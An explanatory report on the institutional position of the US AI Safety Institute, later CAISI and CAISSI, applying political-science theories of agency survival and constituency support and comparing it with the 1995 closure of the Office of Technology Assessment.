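# Industry and congressional support as protection for the US AI Safety Institute

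## The institute and the powers Washington has over it

The US AI Safety Institute is a small federal office that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and writes guidance on how to test them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it "the institute" under all three names.

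Political scientists have long argued that a government agency survives by gaining outside supporters who benefit from its work and will make an effort to defend it. The institute had such supporters early on. In 2024, AI companies, advocacy groups and legislators of both parties asked Congress to write it into law, but Congress did not. The next administration renamed the institute, gave it a new mission, went through two directors between April and July 2026 and stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, but did not close it. Whether the supporters helped keep it open depends on what they could protect, and from whom.

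### What Commerce set up in 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Two days later, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety, her department announced that it would create the institute through NIST to support the duties the order had given Commerce. According to the press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly evaluating the most advanced models. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments in which researchers could test for emerging risks.

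The day after the announcement, NIST (2023) invited outside organizations to join a consortium on evaluation methods and called the consortium a core element of the new institute. The institute did not have a director until about three months later.

NIST and the Commerce Department have placed the institute inside NIST under each administration, and since July 2026 NIST's director has also been its acting head. Press accounts sometimes get this wrong. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), called it an independent division of the Commerce Department.

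The institute has never had power to compel anyone. The plan for it that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released in May 2024 consisted of testing, guidelines and technical research, with no mention of licences or penalties (summarized in U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). The institute also had no general AI law to enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, as of June 2025, Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the summer of 2026, says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute.

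The institute instead relies on companies' consent for access to their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Under the terms in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release. It would work with the companies on research into measuring capabilities and risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and the institute could warn a company that a model was dangerous but not block its release.

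Voluntary cooperation still gives the institute substantial access. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The institute would learn much less if it could test only released models. Developers are unusual supporters because they can lobby for the institute like anyone else, but they also supply the models it tests and can withdraw that access.

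Congress initially gave the institute only $10 million, in the appropriation for fiscal year 2024. Four senators, two from each party, had asked for initial funding, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists the intended uses: experts in capability evaluation and red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), a joint research center, and the consortium. In the same year, the budget of NIST, the institute's parent agency, fell by more than 10 percent, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025).

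### Who can change it, and how

Officials in Washington have five main ways to change an office like this one: an executive order, a decision by the secretary, the choice of a director, an appropriation and an authorization. Only the last two need a vote in Congress.

An executive order directs the agencies under the president, within the laws Congress has passed, and the next president can cancel it. A presidential memorandum works much the same way. Biden issued one on national security in October 2024 that made the institute the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary testing. It also gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models, according to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024), a piece by a Washington advocacy group. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day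 back in office, as recorded in a note to the US Code on the website CustomsMobile. In a further order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked one. The institute had lost the order it was meant to carry out, but it stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it and had not yet decided what to do with it.

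The secretary of commerce could change the institute's name and tasks without a vote or a hearing. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, changed both in a press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Seven months earlier, the Center for AI Policy had warned that the institute's scope could shift, or the institute could disappear, "through simple department-level action".

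A memo is enough to change the institute's duties because no statute lists them. Congress gives duties and money to NIST, and the department has wide latitude in dividing the work among offices, including the institute. An official who removes one of the institute's duties therefore breaks no law, and a company or legislator who objects has no obvious ground for a lawsuit. The secretary's power extends to the testing agreements. When NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it added that the institute had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives. Reporting lines can change just as informally. According to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report carried by CNA and based on an article in The Information, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the institute about six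 months before October 2026.

The executive branch also chooses the institute's director on its own. Raimondo named the first, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, and later named a head of AI safety and other senior staff. The director of NIST, who is one level above, needs Senate confirmation, a process that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) followed for the present director, Arvind Raman. Senators can therefore question a NIST nominee in public and vote no, but they have no such opportunity with the institute's director. When Chris Fall resigned from that post in July 2026, Commerce told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that Raman would also serve as the institute's acting director.

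Congress controls the institute's funding through appropriations, which give an agency funds, usually for one year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, from the Congressional Research Service, defines an authorization as any statutory provision that defines the government's authority to act, including one that establishes or continues an agency. In the standard sequence, Congress authorizes first and appropriates afterwards, but neither the Constitution nor any general statute requires a specific authorizing act before an appropriation (Congressional Research Service, 2016). A statute that gives an agency functions that require money is sufficient authority. NIST has such statutes, so Congress could fund the institute in 2024 without ever having established it in law.

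An annual appropriation helps the institute, but it expires, and supporters have to win it again the next year. Any conditions Congress attaches to the money usually expire with it. The executive branch can also find some funds on its own. Transformer reported that part of the institute's 2026 budget was a loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology.

Authorization works differently, mainly because of the word "shall". A bill to authorize the institute under its second name, as posted on the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor, provides that the director of NIST "shall establish" the center and lists its purposes. If such a bill became law, a secretary who closed the center while it had funds would be breaking the law. Only another statute could remove the duty, which would require passage by both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The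 Congressional Research Service adds that statutory duties survive even when their funding lapses. But the same sentence of the bill begins "Subject to the availability of appropriations", and if Congress provided no funds, the director would have no money to establish the center.

### Existence, money, mission and independence

An agency can lose a great deal without closing, so it matters which of four parts of the institute its supporters are trying to defend.

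Existence means that the office stays open, under whatever name, with a staff and somebody in charge. Money means enough funding each year to do the work. Mission means the office's tasks, its priorities and the officials it answers to. Independence, for a technical office like this one, means that it can choose staff for their expertise and publish findings that are awkward for the White House or a company.

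The institute can keep some of the four and lose others. A secretary can keep an office open but redirect it to other work, as Lutnick did in 2025. Congress can fund an office generously while the White House picks its director and decides which of its reports to release. Supporters may also not want all four equally. A developer that wants a single government office to deal with on testing needs the institute to exist and be competent, but has less reason to insist that it publish its findings. An advocacy group that wants the public to know about dangerous models would give publication a higher priority.

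A statute would most strongly protect the institute's existence. It would give the mission some protection, since officials could not drop a duty that Congress had listed, though they could underfund it or give it the lowest priority. It would protect funding less, because authorizing a sum only permits Congress to appropriate it later. Protection for independence would depend almost entirely on the drafting. A law that requires NIST to run a testing center would leave the choice of director and the release of reports under the same control as now, unless Congress added something like a fixed term or a duty to publish. Transformer argued that writing the institute into law would help insulate it from political influence and keep a hostile administration from easily eliminating it. The second claim follows from how authorization works, but the first is too optimistic about a bill with no provisions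 on staffing or publication.

Without a statute, all four depend on how much cooperation from companies officials expect to lose by making a change, or how much trouble they expect from members of Congress. Those consequences can be serious, but they are political and vary with who is in office and who is paying attention.

### Timeline, October 2023 to November 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
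- 1 November 2023: Commerce announces the institute, inside NIST.
- February 2024: Raimondo names Elizabeth Kelly its first director.
- March 2024: Congress appropriates the first $10 million.
- 23 April 2024: More than 80 organizations ask Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full, in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped to lead.
- May 2024: Raimondo releases the institute's strategic vision.
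- 29 August 2024: The institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- October 2024: Biden gives the institute further duties in a national security memorandum.
- Autumn 2024: AI developers, industry bodies and advocacy groups ask Congress to authorize the institute.
- 3 January 2025: The 118th Congress ends without authorizing it.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Order 14110.
- June 2025: Lutnick renames the institute CAISI and changes its mission.
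- January 2026: Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, says he will introduce a bill to authorize it, MeriTalk reports.
- April 2026: The White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, after four days.
- April 2026: Chris Fall becomes director.
- 5 May 2026: The institute announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: The administration stops the institute from publishing its model assessments.
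- Late June 2026: The House science committee marks up a bill to authorize the institute.
- 30 June 2026: Arvind Raman takes office as director of NIST, according to NIST (2026).
- 20 July 2026: Axios reports Fall's resignation; Raman becomes acting director.
- August 2026: Members of Congress start asking why the assessments have stopped.
- By 12 October 2026: The institute has its third name, CAISSI.
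- 12 October 2026: The Information reports a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports that the institute still has no permanent head.
- 24 November 2026: The institute seeks comments on a draft guideline, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "SI" is the administration's term for AI.

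## Why supporters are thought to help agencies survive

The political scientist Norton Long began his 1949 essay "Power and Administration" with an agency that has a statute, executive orders and court rulings on its side but cannot act because it lacks political backing. "The lifeblood of administration is power," Long wrote, and an organization chart supplies only some of it. American parties were too loosely organized to give each agency a mandate and then stand behind it, as a disciplined party that won an election on a program could. A president and Congress could set up an agency and lose interest within a year, or fight each other over it. Administrators who relied on the chain of command alone would therefore often have authority without enough support to use it, and they had to find the rest of that support among clients, allied groups and friendly legislators.

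Herbert Simon and two co-authors tied this to survival a year later. They wrote, in a passage quoted in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004), that an agency looks to legislators, clients and other groups for the power it needs "to carry on its program and survive". Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi later predicted that an agency would be most at risk of closure just after its creation and become safer every year, because its ties to clients strengthen with time.

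Long did not consider this search for support corrupt. He expected competition among agencies to produce some coordination across the government. Durant (2015), in *Whither Power in Public Administration?*, found that this expectation had held up poorly and that the system Long defended had produced a bias toward special interests.

### What agencies give their supporters

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied what one agency gave up in exchange for support. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal corporation that built dams, sold electricity and made fertilizer in a poor region of the South. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions, and they handed much of the farm program to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. The colleges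 and their allies then defended the TVA in Washington and in return gained a large say over its policy. The TVA's farm program favored more prosperous farmers, its agricultural staff sided with the colleges against rival federal farm agencies, and it gave up plans to keep wide strips of reservoir shoreline in public ownership.

Selznick defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to head off a threat to its stability or existence. He separated formal co-optation, in which outsiders get seats and titles, from informal co-optation, in which they get real influence and often no public role. The Tennessee Valley Authority did both, and the informal kind changed its policy more. The agency's own managers made that change without needing an order from the White House. Support of this sort protects an agency's existence but weakens its mission and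 independence.

The political scientist Francis Rourke treated support as one of an agency's two basic resources, along with expertise. As Ellison (1995) summarizes his argument in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, every agency has some of both, and strong agencies differ from weak ones in how well their leaders use them and how committed their staff are to the mission. An agency's supporters, or constituency, may be the clients it serves, or legislators and other officials. Where those supporters are located also matters. Ellison cites a comparison of seven natural-resource agencies by Jeanne Clarke and Daniel McCool, who found that the Forest Service could adapt a new environmental law to its own purposes, while the Bureau of Reclamation, whose support was confined to one region, adapted less well.

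James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that who organizes around a policy depends on how widely its benefits and costs are shared. If a few firms receive a large benefit and millions of taxpayers each pay a few cents, the firms organize and the taxpayers do not. Wilson called this client politics. In what he called entrepreneurial politics, the benefit is spread thinly across the public and the cost falls on a few firms. Those firms organize against the policy, so it needs a skilled advocate who can rouse everyone else. When benefits and costs are both concentrated, organized groups fight each other. When both are spread widely, no group has much reason to organize, and the outcome depends more on public opinion and leaders' views.

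The US AI Safety Institute falls into more than one of Wilson's categories. A single federal office that can test models competently provides a concentrated benefit to a handful of developers at a tiny cost to taxpayers. Publishing an unfavorable assessment informs everyone a little but can hurt one company a great deal. Wilson's scheme therefore suggests that support will be well organized for testing and much weaker for publishing.

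### The argument, premise by premise

These writers emphasized different things, but the claim that supporters protect an agency can be put as a single argument:

1. Some people outside the agency gain from its work.
2. They can organize well enough to act together.
3. They can impose a cost on the political principals (the elected and appointed officials who can direct the agency), for example by lobbying, withholding cooperation, criticizing them in public or blocking something else they want.
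4. They would impose that cost over the particular change the principals have in mind.

If all four hold, and the principals can see that they would lose more than they would gain from changing the agency, they will leave it as it is.

The early premises look fairly secure for the institute in 2024. Developers gained from the institute, were few enough to coordinate, and controlled access to the models it tested. Advocacy groups had less to withhold, though they could give legislators arguments and the press quotations.

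The argument is weakest in its final step, especially for a reorientation, in which an agency stays open but gets a new mission, new priorities or a new reporting line. Unlike closure, which takes something from every supporter, a reorientation may take nothing from some of them. A company that wants one office to deal with on testing still has that office, perhaps with a mission it likes better. Others may dislike the change but judge it too small to justify a quarrel with an administration whose help they need on contracts, export licences or regulation. Supporters who agreed that the office should exist may also never have agreed on what it should do, so a reorientation can split the coalition.

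Supporters also find it harder to resist a secretary's decision than a bill. A bill to abolish a statutory agency gives them a chance to oppose it at hearings and before votes. When a secretary redirects an office by press release, supporters learn of the decision only afterwards. They then have to persuade an official to reverse himself in public, which is usually harder than persuading him to drop a plan.

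Wilson's work on agency behavior suggests a limit to redirection. He argued that an agency's critical tasks, the work its staff do day to day, tend to persist through reorganizations and changes of leadership. Ellison gives the example of the Army Corps of Engineers after the environmental law of 1969. Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber found that the Corps had adopted new goals, restructured itself, reported on environmental work and opened its decisions to the public. It still developed water resources, and new projects were at most delayed or modified. A new mission statement is therefore weak evidence that an agency's work has changed. But the Corps was an old organization with a dominant profession and strong allies, and a small office less than two years old has much less to keep its work from changing.

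### How often agencies end

For a long time, scholars asserted that agencies were nearly immortal but did not count how many had ended. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the organizations inside federal executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the original organizations, about 15 percent, had ended.

That figure is too low as a general death rate. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's method missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, and so left out the short-lived ones. It also left out agencies outside the departments. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to list 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. His article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent,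 the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his findings.

Lewis then estimated what raised or lowered the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the president in office at the agency's creation. It roughly doubled under unified government, when the president and Congress were from the same party. It rose most, by 236 percent, when one party had controlled the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive had created alone.

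Carpenter and Lewis reanalyzed a cleaned version of the same data, without temporary agencies and two courts. Of its 398 agencies, 227 (57 percent) had ended. They found that an agency's risk of being ended starts low, peaks at around five years and then falls, which contradicts Downs. In their most flexible model, the risk was lower in the first year than in the fifth, but the second and fifth years were statistically indistinguishable. One explanation they consider, which fits the constituency theory well, is that the founding coalition protects an agency at first but then breaks up, and the agencies that last are those that have found their own supporters by then. They prefer the explanation that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is failing or disloyal.

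They put that explanation into a formal model. A politician watches an agency's failures and acts of disloyalty accumulate, compares the total with what an average agency would have produced, and ends the agency when the excess passes a threshold. In simplified form:

threshold = cost of termination + value of waiting to learn more

Governments have reason to wait before terminating an agency because termination is practically irreversible. Supporters make termination harder, since the government must buy off the agency's constituents and win over legislators who have come to value it. The threshold for closing a better-connected agency is therefore higher, so it can survive more failures. The model also implies that governments short of money should close fewer agencies, since closures cost money up front. In the data, agencies were less likely to be closed when deficits were larger, although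 this result weakened in some versions of the analysis that controlled for the number of new agencies.

The institute was in danger on paper by January 2025. It had no statute, the president was not from the party that had created it, and his party held both houses of Congress. Multiplying Lewis's estimates for a hostile president and for unified government gives a risk about 3.3 times that of a similar office under a friendly president and divided government. His 236 percent figure does not apply, because Republicans already controlled the House when Commerce set the institute up. The institute was also in its second year, when risk is close to its peak. These estimates are averages over 50 years of very different agencies, so they cannot show which agencies will end.

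Whether the institute "survived" depends partly on the definition. The three studies drew the line in different places:

| Study | Agencies | Ended | What counts as the end | Would a new name and new functions be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Units of executive departments, 1923 and 1973 | 27 | The organization no longer continues as an identifiable group of people, under any name | No |
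| Lewis | 426 agencies begun 1946–1997 | 251 | Elimination with all functions, or a change of name, location and functions together | No, unless it also moved |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of these agencies | 227 | The *Manual* lists it as terminated, and its name, functions, personnel and organization have changed | No, unless the staff and structure changed too |

Lewis's rule would not count the June 2025 renaming as an agency death, because the institute stayed inside NIST. His looser rule for births counted an agency as new if it had a new name and different functions from any earlier agency, so the renamed center could arguably enter the data as a birth without a matching death. It might not appear at all, since Lewis left out offices too small for the *Manual*.

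Studies of abolition mostly classify reorientation as survival. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means we can't learn much about reorientation from their findings. Lewis acknowledged that his percentage would be higher if he counted agencies whose missions had changed so much that they were fundamentally different organizations. Carpenter and Lewis set aside what they call de facto termination, where an agency keeps its name but loses the means to work, on the grounds that it is rare and often leads to formal closure anyway. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) likewise distinguish ending an agency from ending a policy, and an administration can do either without the other.

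Another limitation of the studies is that they did not measure outside support. Lewis argued that statutory agencies lasted longer because only another law could normally end them and because they were better placed to win supporters on the congressional committees that authorize and fund them. His estimate combines these two effects. It may also reflect that agencies with many supporters are more likely to get a statute in the first place.

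### A worked example

Suppose a new president inherits a small testing office from a predecessor he dislikes. He can abolish it, halve its budget, redirect it to his own priorities or leave it alone. The numbers below are invented, and a point is a unit of political value to him.

The brackets show how much damage he should expect from each group of supporters over each option. This is the damage the group could do him multiplied by the chance that it would do so over that option.

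| | Damage if they fight | Abolish | Cut | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 70% (7) | 30% (3) | 0% (0) |
| Legislators | 5 | 80% (4) | 20% (1) | 20% (1) |
| Advocacy groups | 5 | 60% (3) | 20% (1) | 40% (2) |
| Total expected cost | | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| President's gain | | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Gain minus cost | | −4 | −1 | +4 |

He redirects the office because leaving it alone scores zero. He would most like to abolish it, but its supporters have made the penalty for that too high. Without them he would have closed the office, since 10 is more than 7 or 4. Their support therefore kept the office open but did nothing to protect its old mission.

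The result depends on the zero in the companies' row. If there were a 60 percent chance that they would fight a redirection, the president's expected loss from it would rise from 3 to 9. He would then lose more than he gained from any change, so he would leave the office alone. The companies are equally powerful in both versions, and the only difference is whether they care enough about the mission to use that power.

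The same outcome can also arise without supporters. Suppose this president sees some use for a testing office, so abolishing it gains him only 3 points. He redirects it instead because that gains him 7. Or suppose he wants to close it but a statute prevents this, and repeal would take 10 points of effort in Congress. Abolition then gains him nothing on net, so he again redirects the office. An observer who sees only a renamed office with a new mission cannot tell which of these happened.

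### Whether supporters protect agencies or follow power

The main objection to the constituency theory is that agencies may have supporters because they already please the people in power. Companies and interest groups want good relations with an office the president values, and they have little reason to spend effort on one he is about to close. Surviving agencies would then tend to have many supporters even if those supporters had done nothing to save them.

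Some of the evidence fits the objection. If outside groups were enough to protect an agency, a change of party in the White House should matter little, because the groups usually remain. Lewis found that it matters a lot. He concludes that agencies "never escape the politics that created them": the coalition behind an agency defends it while that coalition holds office, and its opponents attack it when they take power. This evidence is not decisive, since a group's influence may itself depend on which party is in power. A lobby with close ties to one party can lose its access when the other takes office.

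James, Petrovsky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be ended than others. Heavy media attention made ministers more likely to end an agency, so a loud campaign to save one could backfire.

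An agency's formal design is another rival explanation for its survival. Congress has often tried to insulate agencies from the president, and Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asked whether insulated agencies last longer. If they do, the law explains some of the survival that scholars attribute to supporters. But insulation can also lead governments to close agencies. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, a study of Swedish agencies from 1960 to 2014, finds that an agency ran a considerably greater risk of termination when an ideological opponent of the government had appointed its head. Swedish agency heads serve fixed terms, so ministers who cannot simply replace a head may abolish or reorganize the agency instead. An American administration that can change an office's director at will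 has less need to abolish the office.

Constituencies can also be hostile. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, part of the Department of Agriculture, had annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and its survey of a Mississippi community had annoyed Southern conservatives. The Farm Bureau had also long opposed the agency. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, ended the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and divided its functions between two other agencies. Lewis uses this as an example of opponents waiting for their chance. It also shows that research offices can make enemies by publishing what they find.

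The clearest evidence that supporters protected the institute, and that it was not merely popular, would be a plan to close it that officials dropped after companies or legislators complained, especially if officials gave the complaints as their reason. The next best evidence would come from a disagreement between supporters and the president. If the supporters want a report published and the president does not, its release is some evidence of their influence. When both want the same thing, it is hard to tell from the outcome who caused it. It would also help to know whether the same administration closed similar offices that were just as useful to it but had fewer supporters.

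Some forms of support also take more effort than others. A company can sign a joint letter with almost no effort, and may do so to look responsible. Refusing to hand over a model until officials reverse a decision, or holding up a bill the president wants, is much harder. Officials have reason to take these harder actions more seriously, and so do scholars trying to judge how much the supporters cared.

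### What the theory predicts for the institute

The theory yields different predictions for the institute's existence, money, mission and independence, because its supporters have different stakes in each.

The institute's existence should be better protected than its other features, because closure is the one change that developers, legislators and advocacy groups would all have reason to oppose. If the theory is right, an administration that dislikes the institute is likely to try to change it without closing it. If the objection is right, the institute will stay open as long as the administration finds it useful, whatever its supporters do. Closure despite strong, politically damaging opposition would count heavily against the theory. Survival would be much weaker evidence for it, unless there were signs that officials had wanted to close the institute.

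Supporters should have some success in securing funding for the institute. They can ask each year during the appropriations process, and they have only a small number of committee members to persuade. The sums are also small enough that few people would organize to oppose the spending. The strongest evidence of supporters' influence would be Congress providing more than the president requested. Funding that tracks the president's requests would suggest that they had little effect.

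The institute's mission is likely to mostly follow the preferences of whoever is in office, with the exception of testing, which is likely to continue under almost any name. Developers value competent testing by people they can talk to in confidence, and Wilson's point about critical tasks also suggests that the institute's daily work will outlast changes in its official purpose. Work that matters mainly to advocacy groups is easier to drop. If developers made a serious effort to defend work that doesn't directly benefit them, the theory's account of their motives would be wrong.

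The institute's independence is probably what supporters would protect least, because its benefits are divided among many people who each gain little, and the companies with the most leverage have the least reason to defend it. If officials stopped publication or dismissed a director, advocacy groups and a few legislators would probably protest, but the administration could ignore them with few consequences. A developer withholding its models until the institute could publish again would contradict this prediction.

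## Two earlier research agencies that Congress attacked in 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 on a promise to shrink the federal government, and two small research agencies were among their early targets. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) studied which medical treatments work. Each had a statute that established it and listed its duties, which is what supporters of the US AI Safety Institute would ask for in 2024. OTA closed in September 1995. AHCPR survived but stopped doing the work that had drawn opposition.

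### What OTA did and who used it

Congress created OTA in 1972 because members were relying on the executive branch for technical advice about its own proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Chuck Mosher, who told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The new office was meant to identify a technology's likely benefits and harms early. It set out options for Congress without recommending one, and over 23 years it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. In 1994 it issued 51 reports and testified before committees 38 times, according to AIP.

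The statute gave OTA more independence than a bare authorization would have. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, set its policies. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove him sooner. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The law allowed OTA to publish its findings, except for national security material and some other material.

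OTA was small. Its appropriation reached $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, and Congress capped the agency's own employees at 143, although counts that seem to include contractors come to about 200.

OTA's managers worked hard to stay neutral. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) describes how John Gibbons, its director in the 1980s, kept the agency out of controversy. By 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. But after OTA published work critical of President Reagan's missile defense plan, the conservative Heritage Foundation accused some OTA staff of political bias. Senator Jesse Helms called the work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988.

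Congressional committees used OTA the most. An interview in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* identifies this as one of its main weaknesses, since ordinary members had much less to do with it. Blair (2013), in *Congress's Own Think Tank*, also lists limited support among rank-and-file members as a cause of its closure. In the Senate debate in July 1995, Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, said that the Congressional Research Service had produced 11,000 reports in the previous year and OTA only 50. The comparison was unfair to OTA, whose major studies could take 18 months or more, but it did indicate that most members would miss the Congressional Research Service more.

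### How Congress closed it

The House bill to fund Congress for fiscal year 1996 contained no money for OTA. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, said that other agencies could do the same work. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed restoring the money. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, offered a compromise that would cut OTA's budget to $15 million and move the agency into the Library of Congress.

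The House accepted Houghton's changes 228 to 201 but then rejected the amended proposal 213 to 214. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to set the result aside. The next day, Packard told members that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed the amendment. They passed it anyway, 220 to 204, according to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995).

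OTA did worse in the Senate. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed an amendment to give it $15 million, with Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens among his co-sponsors. On 20 July the Senate voted 54 to 45 to table the amendment, which killed it. The roll call in the Congressional Record (1995) shows ten Republicans voting to save OTA and ten Democrats voting against it. The motion to table would have failed if those ten Democrats had voted with the rest of their party.

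Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania was one of the Republicans who voted to table. Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides* reports that OTA's director, Roger Herdman, had gone to Specter's office hoping for his help.

A conference committee of both houses met to settle the differences between the two bills, and on 27 July it sided with the Senate. According to the Congressional Record, the conferees took $14,999,000 from the Congressional Research Service to restore funding for the Library of Congress. That was almost exactly what the House had set aside for OTA. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office, about a sixth of its annual running cost. OTA shut on 29 September, as Houghton (1995) had told the House the day before in *In Memoriam*.

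### Why OTA's supporters lost

OTA had defenders in both parties, some of whom opposed their own leaders. But most of its work benefited Congress or the public as a whole. Hollings credited OTA with the idea of auctioning radio spectrum, which he said had raised $12 billion in two years. If he was right, that one idea raised more than 500 times OTA's annual budget. But the gain went to taxpayers in general, few of whom would have known about OTA's role.

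Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who sat on OTA's board, argued that Congress needed advice from a body with no ties to special interests. That independence was a good reason to keep the office, but it also meant that no industry stood to lose much if it closed. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) warned that OTA could lose its line in the budget without significant public support.

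The 1994 election had also weakened OTA's ties to the people who ran Congress. In the 1980s, many members of its board had chaired standing committees. After the election, Republicans chaired every committee in both houses, and many of the new chairs had spent years in the minority. Some Republicans on the board, including Grassley and Houghton, stayed loyal to OTA, but their party's leaders wanted budget cuts to start with Congress itself.

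OTA was a convenient place to begin because it accounted for about 1 percent of the spending on Congress and its agencies. Fazio later told The Washington Spectator that OTA's opponents saw it as "a symbolically important entity to get rid of". Hollings complained during the debate that colleagues wanted to be able to tell voters they had abolished something.

Any plan to save OTA threatened another agency's budget. Packard said that Houghton's version would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress and prevent it from cataloging a quarter of its new holdings. Hollings avoided such a large cut to the Library by spreading the cuts over several accounts, including the one for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. But GAO was already losing about a quarter of its budget over two years, and Reid, who had long overseen these accounts, objected on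 its behalf. OTA's supporters had to persuade senators to take money from agencies that senators and their staff used more often than OTA.

OTA's dependence on Congress also limited its ability to defend itself. Herdman could answer criticisms at hearings, but AIP noted that he was in a difficult position because the legislators who wanted to close his office controlled it.

A dispute over the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator that Congress had canceled in 1993, shows another drawback of this dependence. Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who led the Senate effort to close OTA, asked why it had never studied the project. Hollings replied that committee chairs had to request studies, and that the relevant chairs did not want one because they already favored the collider (Congressional Record, 1995). If he was right, OTA's most important users had kept it from examining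 a project they liked, and OTA's opponents then used the lack of a study against the agency.

Opponents argued that OTA duplicated work other agencies could do, which was a serious objection that did not depend on politics. Packard acknowledged that OTA's staff were good professionals but thought they could work elsewhere. Grassley answered that 58 percent of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 percent of GAO's, and that GAO relied on OTA for technical analysis. His figures suggest that GAO could not have taken over OTA's work immediately, but it might have learned to do it.

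### A law without money

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, which still provides for an Office of Technology Assessment with a director, a board and a list of duties. The office has no staff because Congress stopped funding it.

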